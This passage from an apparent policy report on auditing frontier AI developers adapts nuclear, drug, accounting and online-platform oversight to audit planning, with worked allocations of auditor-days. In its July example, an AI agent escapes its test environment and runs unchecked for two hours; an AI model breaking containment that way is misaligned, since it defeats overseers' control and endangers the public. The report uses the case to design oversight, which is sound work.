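At present a firm's record mainly affects where inspectors look, and under this proposal it would also affect how much they examine. That is a sensible way to use a limited staff, but the smallest samples in the lower range would provide little evidence. As calculated earlier, ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

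The slides also contain a grid that grades quality control deficiencies by impact and likelihood. A deficiency is graded "moderate" if it has high impact and low likelihood, or low impact and high likelihood. This may be tolerable in accounting, but for frontier AI it would give an unlikely theft of model weights the same grade as a frequent clerical error, so the exception for catastrophic findings would still have to apply.

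### The ladder: nuclear plants

The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, gives every plant a baseline of inspection regardless of its record. Inspection findings and a set of performance indicators then determine whether the plant gets additional inspections.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades each finding by colour. Where possible, it bases the colour on how much the problem raises the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase below one in a million is Green, meaning very low significance. White covers increases from one in a million to one in 100,000, Yellow covers one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, and Red covers anything higher. For subjects such as emergency planning, where this calculation doesn't work, the NRC uses decision charts and judgement.

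A table called the action matrix turns the colours into a response. It groups findings and indicators by "cornerstone", an area of safety such as the systems that limit an accident. In simplified form, with the thresholds the Commission set in 2015, it works like this:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results | Baseline inspection |
| 2 | One or two White results | Checks that the operator has found and fixed the causes |
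| 3 | Three White results or one Yellow in a cornerstone | Also examines how far the causes extend |
| 4 | One Red result, several Yellow, or a cornerstone that stays degraded | Examines safety management across the plant |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Does not permit the plant to operate |

Inspectors propose a colour, the operator can contest it at a conference, and a panel of NRC staff decides any colour above Green. The matrix then largely determines the response, and staff need approval from the agency's most senior official below the commissioners to give a plant more or less attention than its column prescribes. To return to baseline inspection, an operator has to pass a supplemental inspection showing that it understood and corrected the cause. For most of the programme's history, a finding also counted in the matrix for at least four quarters, however quickly the operator fixed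 it.

The ladder's best-known failure came at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had grown for years while the NRC regarded the plant as a good performer, and the NRC graded the failure Red only after it was discovered. In 2004 the GAO criticised the agency for having no adequate way to detect early signs of declining safety, and in 2006 the NRC added checks of safety culture. These checks addressed that weakness, but a ladder still can't respond to a problem that nobody has found and graded.

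That makes the baseline important, and the NRC has just reduced it. The commissioners voted on 25 March 2026 for changes that cut baseline inspection hours by 38% when combined with other changes from 2025 and proposed security changes, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cited 25 years of safe operation, better industry performance, new technology, and instructions from Congress and President Trump. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes Chairman Ho Nieh as saying the changes "right-size our oversight program".

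Critics doubt that inspectors can see as much in less time. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. Former NRC chair Allison MacFarlane warned of political influence on the regulator and recalled that self-inspections before the Fukushima disaster had overlooked safety problems. Officials said the cuts would not affect the NRC inspectors stationed at each plant, typically two.

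One of the two changes that bear directly on trends is the NRC's revised test for whether a problem is "more than minor", which an issue must pass before inspectors document it as a finding. The revision will mean fewer documented findings of very low significance (Green), according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Green findings never moved a plant into closer oversight, so the matrix should work much as before. But planners will lose the record of many small, repeated shortfalls that might reveal a trend, and a drop in Green findings after 2026 won't show that plants have improved.

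The other change was to the inspection that checks whether an operator finds and corrects its own problems. The commissioners kept it in the baseline but moved it to every three years, cut the team by two people and limited it to the operator's corrective action programme, as NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* sets out. One commissioner argued in an NRC vote sheet for keeping the inspection because the ability to find and correct problems underlies performance in every cornerstone. The same reasoning applies at a frontier developer, where outsiders see so little that they depend heavily on the company to detect its own problems.

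The NRC could cite a quarter of a century of results from the same programme, at plants that change slowly, to support its cuts, but frontier AI developers have no comparable record to justify minimal baseline inspections.

### The score: drug plants

Several thousand drug plants worldwide supply the American market, and the FDA can't visit them all each year, so it uses a site selection model to rank them for routine inspection. The law has required a risk-based schedule since 2012 and lists factors such as a plant's compliance history, recalls linked to it, the inherent risk of its drugs and the time since its last inspection. The model also uses the type of plant, how many patients its products reach, reports of defects and inspections by trusted foreign regulators.

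Each year, staff at the FDA's drug centre run a model that ranks plants and send the ranking to the office that carries out inspections. The cut-off depends on how many inspections the agency has the resources for, so the same plant might make the list one year and miss it the next even if nothing about it has changed. Inspections prompted by a specific complaint or signal don't depend on the ranking.

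A plant returns to normal scrutiny without a formal decision. A clean inspection improves its compliance history and resets the time since its last visit, so its score falls. The score then rises gradually with time, which should eventually bring even a plant with a spotless record back to the top of the ranking.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose an AI auditor scored two units from 0 to 10 on possible harm, past deficiencies and time since the last examination. Access control gets 9, 6 and 2, and capability testing gets 7, 2 and 9. With equal weights, capability testing comes first, at 6.0 against 5.7. If past deficiencies count double, access control comes first, at 5.8 against 5.0. The FDA can check its weights against decades of inspections and recalls. An AI auditor would have to choose its weights by judgement, so scores reported to a decimal place would look more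 exact than they are.

Scoring plants by risk has also not ensured that they are all inspected. The GAO reported in 2016 that the FDA might never have inspected about a third of the foreign plants on its list. During the pandemic, which stopped most routine visits, the FDA also relied on company records and foreign regulators' reports. In September 2024, an Associated Press analysis found about 2,000 plants that the agency had not inspected in five years, a gap its own guidelines treat as a significant risk. The FDA blamed the departure of experienced inspectors, a plausible explanation that points to a staff shortage more than a fault in the model. When an inspectorate has too few staff, a plant can stay near the top of the ranking for years without being inspected.

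In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign plants. That changes what inspectors are likely to see on arrival, but not how the model ranks the plants.

### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor covers all the main duties and any commitments the company has made under codes of conduct, and gives each one a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Companies published the first reports in late 2024, so auditors can now work from earlier ones.

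The law fixes what the audit covers, so earlier findings mainly affect how thoroughly the auditor tests each duty. The European Commission's audit rules, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, require the auditor to analyse the risks for each duty before testing begins and to update the analysis as evidence comes in. The analysis has three parts. Inherent risk is the chance of a breach given the nature of the service, before considering any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch a breach. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses a breach.

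The auditor must also take into account any earlier audits of the same service and published audits of similar services. A weakness found at one platform can therefore lead to closer testing at another without an order from a regulator.

The rules don't prescribe a formula, but financial auditors often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get the chance that a breach occurs and goes undetected. If an auditor will accept a 5% chance of this, and inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 40%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%. If last year's report showed that the control often failed, the auditor might raise control risk to 80%, which halves the acceptable detection risk to 12.5%.

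That changes how many tests the auditor needs. If a control fails 20% of the time, the probability that seven random tests all pass is 21% (0.8^7), which is low enough in the first case. The second case needs ten tests, because nine would leave a 13.4% chance of seeing no failure. In this example, the bad report has added three tests to the plan. If the control does well in them, next year's auditor has grounds to lower control risk again.

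After an audit that isn't wholly positive, the company has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifies not doing so. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information. The next auditor can then check whether the company made the fixes it publicly promised.

As in Illinois, the weak point is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. The DSA bars auditors from selling the company related services in the year before or after the audit, from taking fees that depend on the result, and from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. These limits help keep auditors independent, but the platform's duties remain vague. It must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which have no agreed measure, and auditors rely partly on benchmarks that the platform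 supplies. A lenient benchmark can therefore produce a good audit result, as can an undemanding safety framework at a frontier developer.

The Commission can investigate for itself and does not have to accept the auditors' conclusions. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Act. The duty to consider earlier reports, including those on other companies, is probably the most useful rule to copy for frontier developers. Illinois could put that duty into guidance.

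### Choosing a rule for five to ten developers

There are so few frontier AI developers that an inspectorate can examine every one each year, as the DSA requires for platforms, without ranking them to decide whom to visit. It can use findings to decide how deeply to examine each unit, since ten developers with twelve units each would have 120 units, too many to test thoroughly.

A focus list suits that choice because it works with few findings and lets auditors apply what they learn at one developer to the others. It requires someone who can read all the reports in full. In Illinois, the two state offices that receive the reports could do this, but an auditor hired by one developer will see only redacted versions of the other developers' reports.

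The list should accompany a short ladder of responses to serious deficiencies. A single critical finding could require a wider examination of related controls, and the developer would return to the baseline only after an auditor had checked the fix. Setting these rules in advance would spare an auditor from negotiating each return visit with a paying client. The ladder would have to use written grades of severity rather than the nuclear thresholds, because no one can yet calculate how much a skipped release review adds to the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

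Who applies the rule also matters. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and EU online platforms. Public bodies were more involved where possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty, the cost of checking claims and the sensitivity of information were all high, and where a few companies dominated the market. Frontier AI fits that description. The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model evaluations and leave most governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight. It did not measure how well the nine regimes worked, so the comparison shows only what governments tend to do. It still supports giving a public body the power to set the focus list and the ladder, even if private auditors do most of the testing.

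| Rule | Suits five to ten developers? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit of every developer, with a risk analysis (DSA) | Yes, as the baseline | There are few enough to cover each year, and earlier reports set the depth of testing |
| Focus list (PCAOB) | Yes, for choosing where to test in depth | It works with few findings and carries lessons between developers, if one body sees all the reports |
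| Ladder (NRC) | Yes, in a short form for serious deficiencies | One finding is enough to trigger it, and fixed steps are harder for a client to resist; grades must rest on judgement |
| Score (FDA) | Not for ranking developers; at most a rough aid for ranking units | Nobody needs to choose which developers to visit, and there are too few outcomes to set the weights |

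## Drawing up the plan and revising it during the year

With a focus list and a ladder of responses, an auditor knows which parts of a developer deserve a closer look, but not how many days to spend on each. Gomez and colleagues describe a five-stage process for turning a developer's risks into a dated plan. They base it on the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. The process is meant for an internal audit team, which works inside the company and reports to its board. An outside auditor can follow the same stages, usually with less access to documents and staff.

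### From a risk to an auditable unit

The team starts by reading the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework to learn what the company wants to do and how much risk it says it will accept. It then draws up a risk register, which ranks risks by likelihood and impact. In the invented register that Gomez and colleagues give, three risks share the top rating of 15: a catastrophic cyberattack by someone misusing the model, theft of the weights by a state, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the three, only the weapons risk has no date of last assessment, so its rating may be little more than a guess, which a planner who sorted by rating alone would miss.

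The rating should describe residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company's controls are applied. Earlier deficiencies affect the plan through this rating. If last year's audit found that filters often failed, the auditor can no longer assume that they reduce the risk of misuse by much, so the rating goes up.

Next, the auditor traces how each risk could lead to harm. For the cyberattack, a model first has to be good at hacking, which capability tests should reveal. Managers then decide whether to release it. If they do, filters should block harmful requests, monitoring should detect an attacker who gets past the filters, and a response team should cut off that attacker's access. Each point where a control could prevent the harm is a candidate auditable unit.

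One unit can lie on several of these paths. The response team, for example, matters for both stolen weights and misuse, so the auditor should trace all the main risks before deciding how important each unit is. Tracing also helps the auditor plan examinations of steps that have no controls, which a list of the developer's existing controls would leave out.

The fourth stage is drawing up the plan. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allots 100 days to tests of hacking capability in the first quarter, 100 to filters in the second and 80 to incident response in the third. Each row lists the information the auditor will need. An outside auditor could use this to arrange access before the quarter begins. The Institute of Internal Auditors also wants the plan to list the audits that would have come next with more resources, and requires the head of audit to explain why any high-risk area is missing.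 Both help a successor distinguish units the auditor judged safe from those the auditor lacked the resources to examine.

The last steps are the fieldwork and the report, and the findings go into the next register. If the developer restricted the evidence too much for the usual "reasonable assurance", the auditor can offer only "limited assurance" and should state what evidence was missing.

### Dividing 300 auditor-days

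Suppose an auditor has 300 auditor-days for one developer, or three people for 20 weeks. The auditor sets aside 60 days as the random share, which it assigns by lottery rather than by past findings. It divides the other 240 days among five units in proportion to each unit's impact multiplied by its estimated deficiency rate. Impact is a grade from 1 to 5 for the harm that a failure could allow.

All the inputs are illustrative. The rates for access control and incident response are the shrunken estimates from the earlier example. Safeguards (here, filters and monitoring) failed three of ten tests, which gives an estimate of 25% by the same method. Nobody has yet tested the other two units, so they start at the average of 20%.

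| Unit | Impact | Estimated deficiency rate | Weight | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 5 | 35% | 1.75 | 71 |
| Safeguards | 5 | 25% | 1.25 | 51 |
| Incident response | 3 | 36% | 1.08 | 44 |
| Capability testing | 5 | 20% | 1.00 | 41 |
| Release decisions | 4 | 20% | 0.80 | 33 |
| Total | | | 5.88 | 240 |

Each point of weight corresponds to 240/5.88, or about 41 days. Incident response has the highest deficiency rate but ranks third because its impact grade is 3. That grade is debatable because several paths to harm involve the response team. If the auditor raises it to 4, incident response gets 55 days and moves into second place, while every other unit loses between two and four days.

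Uncertainty about the rates matters more. The rate for incident response is based on only four tests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 61%. With the other inputs unchanged, incident response would get 19 days at the low end and 66 at the high end, which is more than access control would get. An auditor should therefore treat the split as a starting point and not argue over a difference of three or four days.

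The impact scale is also a weakness, because multiplying by the grade treats a 5 as less than twice as bad as a 3, although a stolen frontier model could do many times the damage of a badly handled incident. If each step up the scale doubled the harm, incident response would drop from 44 days to 22 and access control would rise from 71 to 85. Nobody has the data to settle which scale is right. Auditors should choose one before seeing the results, and keep the exception for a single catastrophic finding whichever scale they choose.

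### Minimum coverage and useful answers

The proportional rule can also leave too little time for each audit. It allots 33 days to release decisions, while Gomez and colleagues allow 80 days for one audit of incident response. At that rate, 240 days would cover about three full audits rather than five.

One remedy is to guarantee every unit a minimum number of days. A minimum of 40 would change this plan very little, giving 69 days to access control, 49 to safeguards, 42 to incident response and 40 to each of the other two. It would have a much larger effect in a plan with twelve units, where the lowest-ranked might otherwise get a week. With a minimum of 80, only three units would fit in a year, so the units would have to be inspected in rotation.

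Another approach is to assign days where the results are most likely to change a decision. Suppose the developer's board will order an overhaul of any unit with an estimated deficiency rate above 20%. Access control is at 35%. If it passed ten more tests in a row, the estimate would still be 14/50, or 28%. Ten straight passes would bring incident response down only to 5/24, or 21%. The board would still order both overhauls, so more testing of either unit would use days without changing the outcome.

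Capability testing is different because ten more tests could change the decision. Three or more failures would raise its estimate to at least 25% and trigger an overhaul, and the auditor currently puts the chance of that at about one in three. So the next ten tests are worth more in capability testing, which the proportional rule ranks fourth, than in access control, which it ranks first.

This rule seems better in principle, but it requires a known decision for the audit to inform and someone who will act on the findings. Auditors have neither under most current regimes. Applied strictly, the rule would also take days away from units already known to be deficient, where someone still has to find out why they fail and whether repairs have worked.

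A sensible compromise is to use the proportional rule for the initial split of days, with a minimum for each unit, and then ask which results within each unit would change anything. Most of the 71 days for access control would go to finding the cause of the known failures and testing the repair, and the 41 days for capability testing would go to finding out how good the tests are.

### How often to reopen the plan

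Gomez and colleagues distinguish how often an auditor revises the plan from how often the auditor examines each unit. Revising the plan takes much less staff time, mainly that of the head of audit. Examining a unit more often takes the time of the whole audit team and of the developer's safety and engineering staff, who have to sit through interviews and find documents.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of planning. A plan drawn up once a year and then left alone meets the profession's minimum, but it doesn't let the auditor respond to anything that happens during the year. An annual plan with updates at fixed intervals, usually quarterly, keeps a stable schedule and still lets the auditor reallocate audit days. Under rolling planning, the auditor monitors the developer's risks continuously and changes priorities whenever the risks change. Gomez and colleagues recommend the annual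 plan with updates as the minimum for a frontier developer and consider rolling planning suitable for a mature, well-funded team.

The Institute of Internal Auditors similarly requires a risk assessment at least once a year and suggests updating the plan every six months, quarterly or even monthly where an organisation is changing fast. With a major model released about every 110 days, quarterly updates would be slightly more frequent than releases.

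Quarterly updates are probably also the most an outside auditor can manage. Rolling planning depends on a steady flow of internal information, which an auditor on an annual contract is unlikely to have. It can also keep an auditor responding to each new alarm without finishing anything. Under the annual audit in Illinois, the auditor can still revise the plan during the year.

Examining the units themselves every quarter would be unusual. Gomez and colleagues report that auditors across industries typically return to high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. They also favor auditing more often after a serious failure, when repeated checks can show whether a repair lasts through further model changes.

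### Matching checks to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose a mix of periodic, event-triggered and automated checks, which can be applied unit by unit. They class governance, safety culture, release gates, incident response and general security as slow-moving, and suggest examining them in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents need a review when they happen, while software settings and the behaviour of models that customers use through the developer's interface need automated monitoring.

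Most units need more than one kind of check. The five in the example might divide as follows.

| Unit | Periodic check | Check after an event | Continuous check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Who can reach the weights, and why | New login system or storage site | Automatic list of accounts with access |
| Safeguards | Design of filters and monitoring | New model, or new tools for an existing one | Share of requests blocked; gaps in monitoring |
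| Incident response | A drill, and a sample of old case files | Any serious incident | Time from alarm to action |
| Capability testing | Choice and quality of tests | New model, before release | None needed |
| Release decisions | Who can stop a release, and whether they ever have | Release against the safety team's advice | None needed |

Continuous checks could spare staff many requests for logs and documents, but they are the least mature option. Somebody has to build and maintain the tools, protect the sensitive data they collect, and audit the tools themselves. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning that this could lead to an "infinite regress" of systems checking systems. For the next year or two, an auditor might do better with two or three simple automatic measures than with a full monitoring programme.

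Besides speed of change, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should consider how much a change affects risk and how uncertain the evidence is. The place where a developer stores its weights may not change for years, but a mistake there could be irreversible, so it deserves more frequent checks than a filter setting that changes weekly and does little harm when wrong.

Their proposal depends on agreeing which changes are big enough to matter. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how large an error must be before it counts as material. There is no such consensus for AI on questions such as how large a gain in capability should reopen an earlier conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want developers to warn auditors of coming changes, but also caution auditors against overreacting to them. Until a standard exists, the auditor and the developer will have to write the thresholds into their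 contract.

### Triggers

A trigger is an event or threshold, fixed in advance, that reopens the plan before its next scheduled update. Writing triggers down protects the auditor from pressure to ignore an awkward incident and the developer from an auditor who reacts to headlines. The thresholds and deadlines in this table are suggestions, because there is no experience with frontier developers to base them on.

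| Trigger | Threshold | What the auditor reconsiders | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | The law requires a report, or the incident exposes a critical deficiency | Every control that should have prevented or stopped it | Five working days |
| Major release | A model crosses a danger threshold in the developer's framework, or gains much wider access to tools | Capability testing and safeguards | Before the release |
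| Framework change | The developer removes or weakens a commitment | The units the commitment covered | Next quarterly update |
| Overdue remediation | A critical fix is a day late, or a medium one 60 days late | The unit, and the managers responsible for the fix | Five working days |

The threshold for reopening the plan after an incident needs the most care. If each of the 19 incidents OpenAI had published by mid-October had reopened an audit plan when it occurred, the auditor would have replanned about once a week in May and June. A severity threshold prevents this, but the auditor should still review the smaller incidents at each quarterly update, since they could form a cluster.

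The auditor also has to learn of the incident. In Illinois, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). An audit contract could require the developer to copy the auditor on its report to the state, which would take almost no extra work.

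Overdue fixes are easier to detect. When a fix is overdue, the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards require the auditor to get an explanation from the managers concerned and record it. The head of audit then decides whether senior managers, by delaying, have in effect accepted more risk than the company allows. It is useful to present delays to an AI developer's board in these terms, because leaving a fix nine months overdue amounts to accepting the risk, even if nobody openly decided to.

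### Who approves a change, and what gives way

In internal auditing, the board approves the plan and any significant change to it. The board, senior managers and the head of audit agree beforehand on what counts as significant. The standards list cancelling or postponing an audit of a major risk as one example. If something urgent comes up between board meetings, the head of audit informs the board immediately and gets formal approval as soon as possible.

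That arrangement doesn't work well for an outside auditor, because a developer whose board had to approve every change could block an examination of its own worst incident. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to adjust an audit's scope as they go, partly because important problems often appear only once the work has started.

It would be better to make audit work easier to add than to drop. After a trigger, the auditor could add work without anyone's consent, up to a limit set in the contract. The limit is a fair protection for the developer, since extra work takes its money and staff time. To drop or postpone an audit of a serious risk, the auditor would need the board's approval and would have to inform the regulator, where there is one. Someone else should have to agree because a friendly auditor and an embarrassed client might both prefer to drop the work.

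The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends reserving a percentage of hours for contingencies but doesn't give a figure. An auditor should use that reserve first when new work comes up during the year. After it runs out, new work should usually replace the scheduled audit with the lowest weight. Checks on critical fixes should stay, and so should the 60 random days, because using them for emergencies would mean they were assigned in response to incidents, like all the other days.

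### The example after an incident in July

Suppose that by the end of June the auditor has finished reviewing access control and safeguards. Of the 240 targeted days, 118 remain: 44 for incident response, 41 for capability testing and 33 for release decisions. In July an agent leaves its test environment. Monitoring raises an alarm within minutes, but nobody stops the run for two hours, much as California alleges happened at OpenAI in September.

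The safeguards audit did not find the route the agent took, so the auditor returns for a quick review of containment. Gomez and colleagues describe focused reviews that take six to eight weeks, and six weeks for one auditor is 30 working days. The plan has no contingency reserve, so those days come out of the 118, leaving 88.

The auditor also raises the impact score for incident response from 3 to 5, because the response team was the last control left and the agent kept running for two hours. The estimated deficiency rate should stay at 36%. The incident shouldn't count as another failed test, because the auditor didn't select it at random, and runs that the team stopped in time left no serious incident to record.

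The new weights are 1.80 for incident response, 1.00 for capability testing and 0.80 for release decisions. Dividing the 88 days in proportion gives 44 days to incident response, 24 to capability testing and 20 to release decisions.

| Unit | Original plan | Remaining days divided by weight | One audit postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Safeguards, including the containment review | 51 | 81 | 81 |
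| Incident response | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Capability testing | 41 | 24 | 41 |
| Release decisions | 33 | 20 | 3 |
| Random share | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Dividing the days by weight leaves two audits with little more than half their planned length, which might prevent either from reaching a firm conclusion. Completing one and postponing the other would probably be better. If the developer expects to release a major model in October, capability testing should keep its 41 days and finish before then. The three days left for release decisions would be enough to check that paperwork exists for the required reviews, and the auditor would have to report the result as limited assurance.

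Release decisions have an impact grade of 4, so postponing them is a significant change that needs the board's approval. In Illinois the auditor would still have to cover whatever the Act requires that year. Release decisions should also go first in the next plan, whatever their weight. Otherwise the lowest-ranked unit could be postponed every year because of an incident, and nobody would learn whether its low rank was correct.

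A reserve of 10% of the targeted days would have covered 24 of the 30 days. Every unit would get a tenth less time from January, but in a quiet year the auditor could use the reserve for the next audits on the list in the autumn.

### Checking that a fix is real

The plan above depends heavily on whether the developer has repaired access control. Suppose the developer replaces the faulty systems, and the auditor then tests 20 access controls at random and finds one failure. If the auditor sets aside the results from the old systems, the estimated failure rate falls to 3/30, or 10%. Access control would then get 26 days instead of 71, a change large enough that the auditor should not make it on the developer's word alone.

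Australian government bodies have overstated their progress on audit recommendations. In a yearly survey, they report having carried out more than 75% of the Australian National Audit Office's (ANAO) recommendations within 24 months. The ANAO has found that about a quarter of the recommendations they describe as implemented are only partly implemented or not implemented at all. If both figures applied to the same recommendations, the share fully implemented would be below 60%. At one department, the ANAO found that the audit committee generally relied on the heads of divisions to report when work was complete. Staff then closed the item in the tracking system, so the committee no longer saw recommendations that the department had only partly carried out. No frontier developer has a public record that would show whether it is more or less reliable than government departments.

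The PCAOB applies five tests to an audit firm's repair of its quality controls, listed in its *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*. The tests would work for an AI developer with little change. Here is how they would apply to the earlier example of the purged incident logs.

| Test | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Change | The new retention rule differs from the old one |
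| Relevance | It deals with the cause, which was deletion before the investigation |
| Design | It covers all flagged sessions, and teams can't opt out |
| Implementation | It is running on every system that stores logs |
| Execution and effectiveness | The auditor can retrieve a flagged session that is 80 days old |

Only the last test requires a long wait. The auditor can read the new setting on the day the developer changes it, but has to wait nearly three months to see whether old sessions still work.

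Failures of operation take even longer to confirm as fixed. If staff skipped a release review, the auditor has to watch later reviews, and there are only about three major releases a year. If staff would still skip one review in five, there is a 51% chance that they will skip none of the three (0.8^3). One good year is therefore weak evidence that staff have stopped skipping reviews, and the auditor could also check smaller releases that follow the same rules.

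### When a deficiency may leave the priority list

In April, two senior Federal Reserve officials, Guynn and Williams (2026), instructed bank examiners in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* to close a formal finding as soon as the bank has fully fixed the problem. Examiners should normally rely on the bank's internal audit to confirm the fix, provided its work is satisfactory, and should not wait to see whether the fix lasts. If the fix later fails, they issue a new finding or take stronger action.

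This policy keeps the list short enough to help a planner, frees days for new problems that would otherwise go to confirming old repairs, and rewards companies that fix things quickly. But it assumes that the company has a working internal audit team and that, if a fix fails, there will be time to find the deficiency again before it causes serious harm. At most frontier developers, internal audit of safety is new or absent. And if the deficiency could let someone steal a model's weights, the theft might be the first evidence that the fix has failed.

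Basing the requirements for closing a deficiency on its severity seems the best way to reconcile the two. An auditor could close a minor deficiency on documents alone and a medium one after a single successful test. A critical one would stay on the priority list until the fix had passed a test on the live system and then another after the next major release, or after six months if no release came sooner. This is less strict than the NRC's long-standing practice of counting findings against nuclear plants for four quarters, but frontier developers change faster. All closed deficiencies should remain in the register so that later auditors can recognise repeats.

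### Repeats and their causes

A repeated deficiency means the earlier repair failed or dealt with a symptom. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* looked at repairs by 34 audit firms, 19 of which the board inspects every year. First-time criticisms were far more likely to end in a satisfactory ruling than repeated ones. Training alone was seldom enough to fix a repeated deficiency, particularly when the firm gave the same course again. In one unsuccessful case, only two of the seven partners who needed the training attended. Firms did better when they combined training with new mandatory tools, monitoring or staffing changes, and when they had found a specific cause. Firms that identified "insufficient planning time" introduced new timetables, whereas those that cited "lack of knowledge" usually gave another general course.

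The analysis is seriously limited as evidence because it compares remedies the PCAOB accepted with those it rejected. It therefore describes what satisfies the regulator, which is not necessarily what prevents recurrence. A satisfactory ruling means "substantial, good-faith progress", and later inspection results are supporting evidence but do not determine the ruling. The PCAOB (2026) posted both staff papers in August as discussion material, not board policy. Still, the advice not to accept the same remedy twice seems sound.

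To recognise a repeat, an auditor should compare the causes of findings rather than their wording. Suppose the 12 access-control failures came from one faulty template, and the developer corrects it. A year later, a different template gives contractors access to the weights. If nobody reviews templates before staff use them, this is the same deficiency, even though the finding looks new because it concerns different people and a different system. Correcting the second template will not prevent another faulty one.

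The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends finding the cause by repeatedly asking why the shortfall exists, with help from the managers who know the system. In this case, the contractors had access because the template allowed it, and the template allowed it because an engineer copied an old one. Nobody caught the mistake because the security team reviews templates only on request, and engineers don't ask when a deadline is close. The auditor started with a system setting and is now asking who can delay a launch.

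A repeat of a critical or medium deficiency should therefore change the plan as well as the priority list. The auditor could take 20 of the 71 days that would go to repeating the same access control tests and spend them on the rules that let engineers bypass the security team, and check whether those rules have weakened other controls.

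## Keeping part of the plan random

An audit plan that follows past findings can confirm itself. Suppose an auditor finds three deficiencies in access control and one in release decisions, then spends most of the next year on access control. The auditor will probably find more deficiencies there, partly from spending more time looking, and the longer list will seem to justify the choice. If release decisions were just as bad all along, the record would not show it.

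The random share, which took up 60 of the 300 auditor-days in the example above, guards against this. The PCAOB's random selection of audits and the NRC's baseline inspections serve a similar purpose.

### How a record reinforces itself

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses recorded crime to decide where police should patrol. It models the software as an urn of coloured balls, where each colour represents an area and each ball represents a recorded finding. An inspector draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the visit turns up a new finding, the inspector adds another ball of that colour.

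Suppose two areas have the same true deficiency rate, but the urn starts with three balls for the first area and one for the second. The first area has a 75% chance of getting the next visit. Because the rates are equal, the next finding also has a 75% chance of coming from the first area, which would raise that area's share of the balls to 4/5. Otherwise its share falls to 3/5. The expected share is 0.75 × 4/5 + 0.25 × 3/5, which is 75% again. The same calculation applies after every later finding, so the expected share never moves towards the correct 50%.

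In any single run, the first area's share of visits drifts for a while and then settles at a level that depends mostly on luck in the early draws. The long-run share follows a beta distribution with the starting counts as its parameters, here Beta(3,1). The first area has a 27% chance of ending up with more than 90% of the visits and a 12.5% chance of ending up with less than half. More visits don't correct the error, because findings keep accumulating in proportion to visits.

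When the true rates differ even slightly, the worse area eventually gets every visit. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where a proportionate split would be about 48% to 52%. With rates this close, it would take extremely long for the worse area to get every visit. In the long run, its total findings must grow about 2,000-fold to halve the ratio of the better area's findings to its own. With rates of 10% and 20%, fourfold growth is enough, which could happen within a few audits. When the difference is small, chance results in the first year's record are a greater risk to an auditor than the eventual concentration of visits in one area.

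Reports from other people weaken the loop because they don't depend on where inspectors go. If reports match the true rates and count as much as inspectors' own findings, two equally bad areas will end up with the same number of visits. But if the true rates are 20% and 10%, the worse area will get 73% of visits, though its proportionate share is 67%. Ensign and colleagues caution that real crime reports are noisy and skewed. Reports about AI developers are also skewed, towards failures outsiders can see.

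They propose giving each finding less weight in areas that inspectors visit more. If 90% of visits go to one of two areas, that area should produce nine times as many findings as the other, even when both are equally bad. They tested this correction in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. Of two areas, one had 57% of the estimated drug use, but under the uncorrected urn model, every patrol ended up going there. With the correction, the share of patrols sent there settled near 57%.

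An auditor can do much the same by dividing the number of failures by the number of tests. The plan in the previous section already used such rates, so it avoids the simplest form of the problem.

However, no correction can produce a rate for a unit that nobody has tested. Rates can also mislead when the auditor picks tests that seem likely to fail. If four of the ten most suspicious accounts have excessive access, the 40% rate applies only to suspicious accounts, and the rate across all accounts could be far lower. To estimate the overall rate, an auditor needs to choose some tests at random, and the register should mark which ones.

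### England's exempt schools

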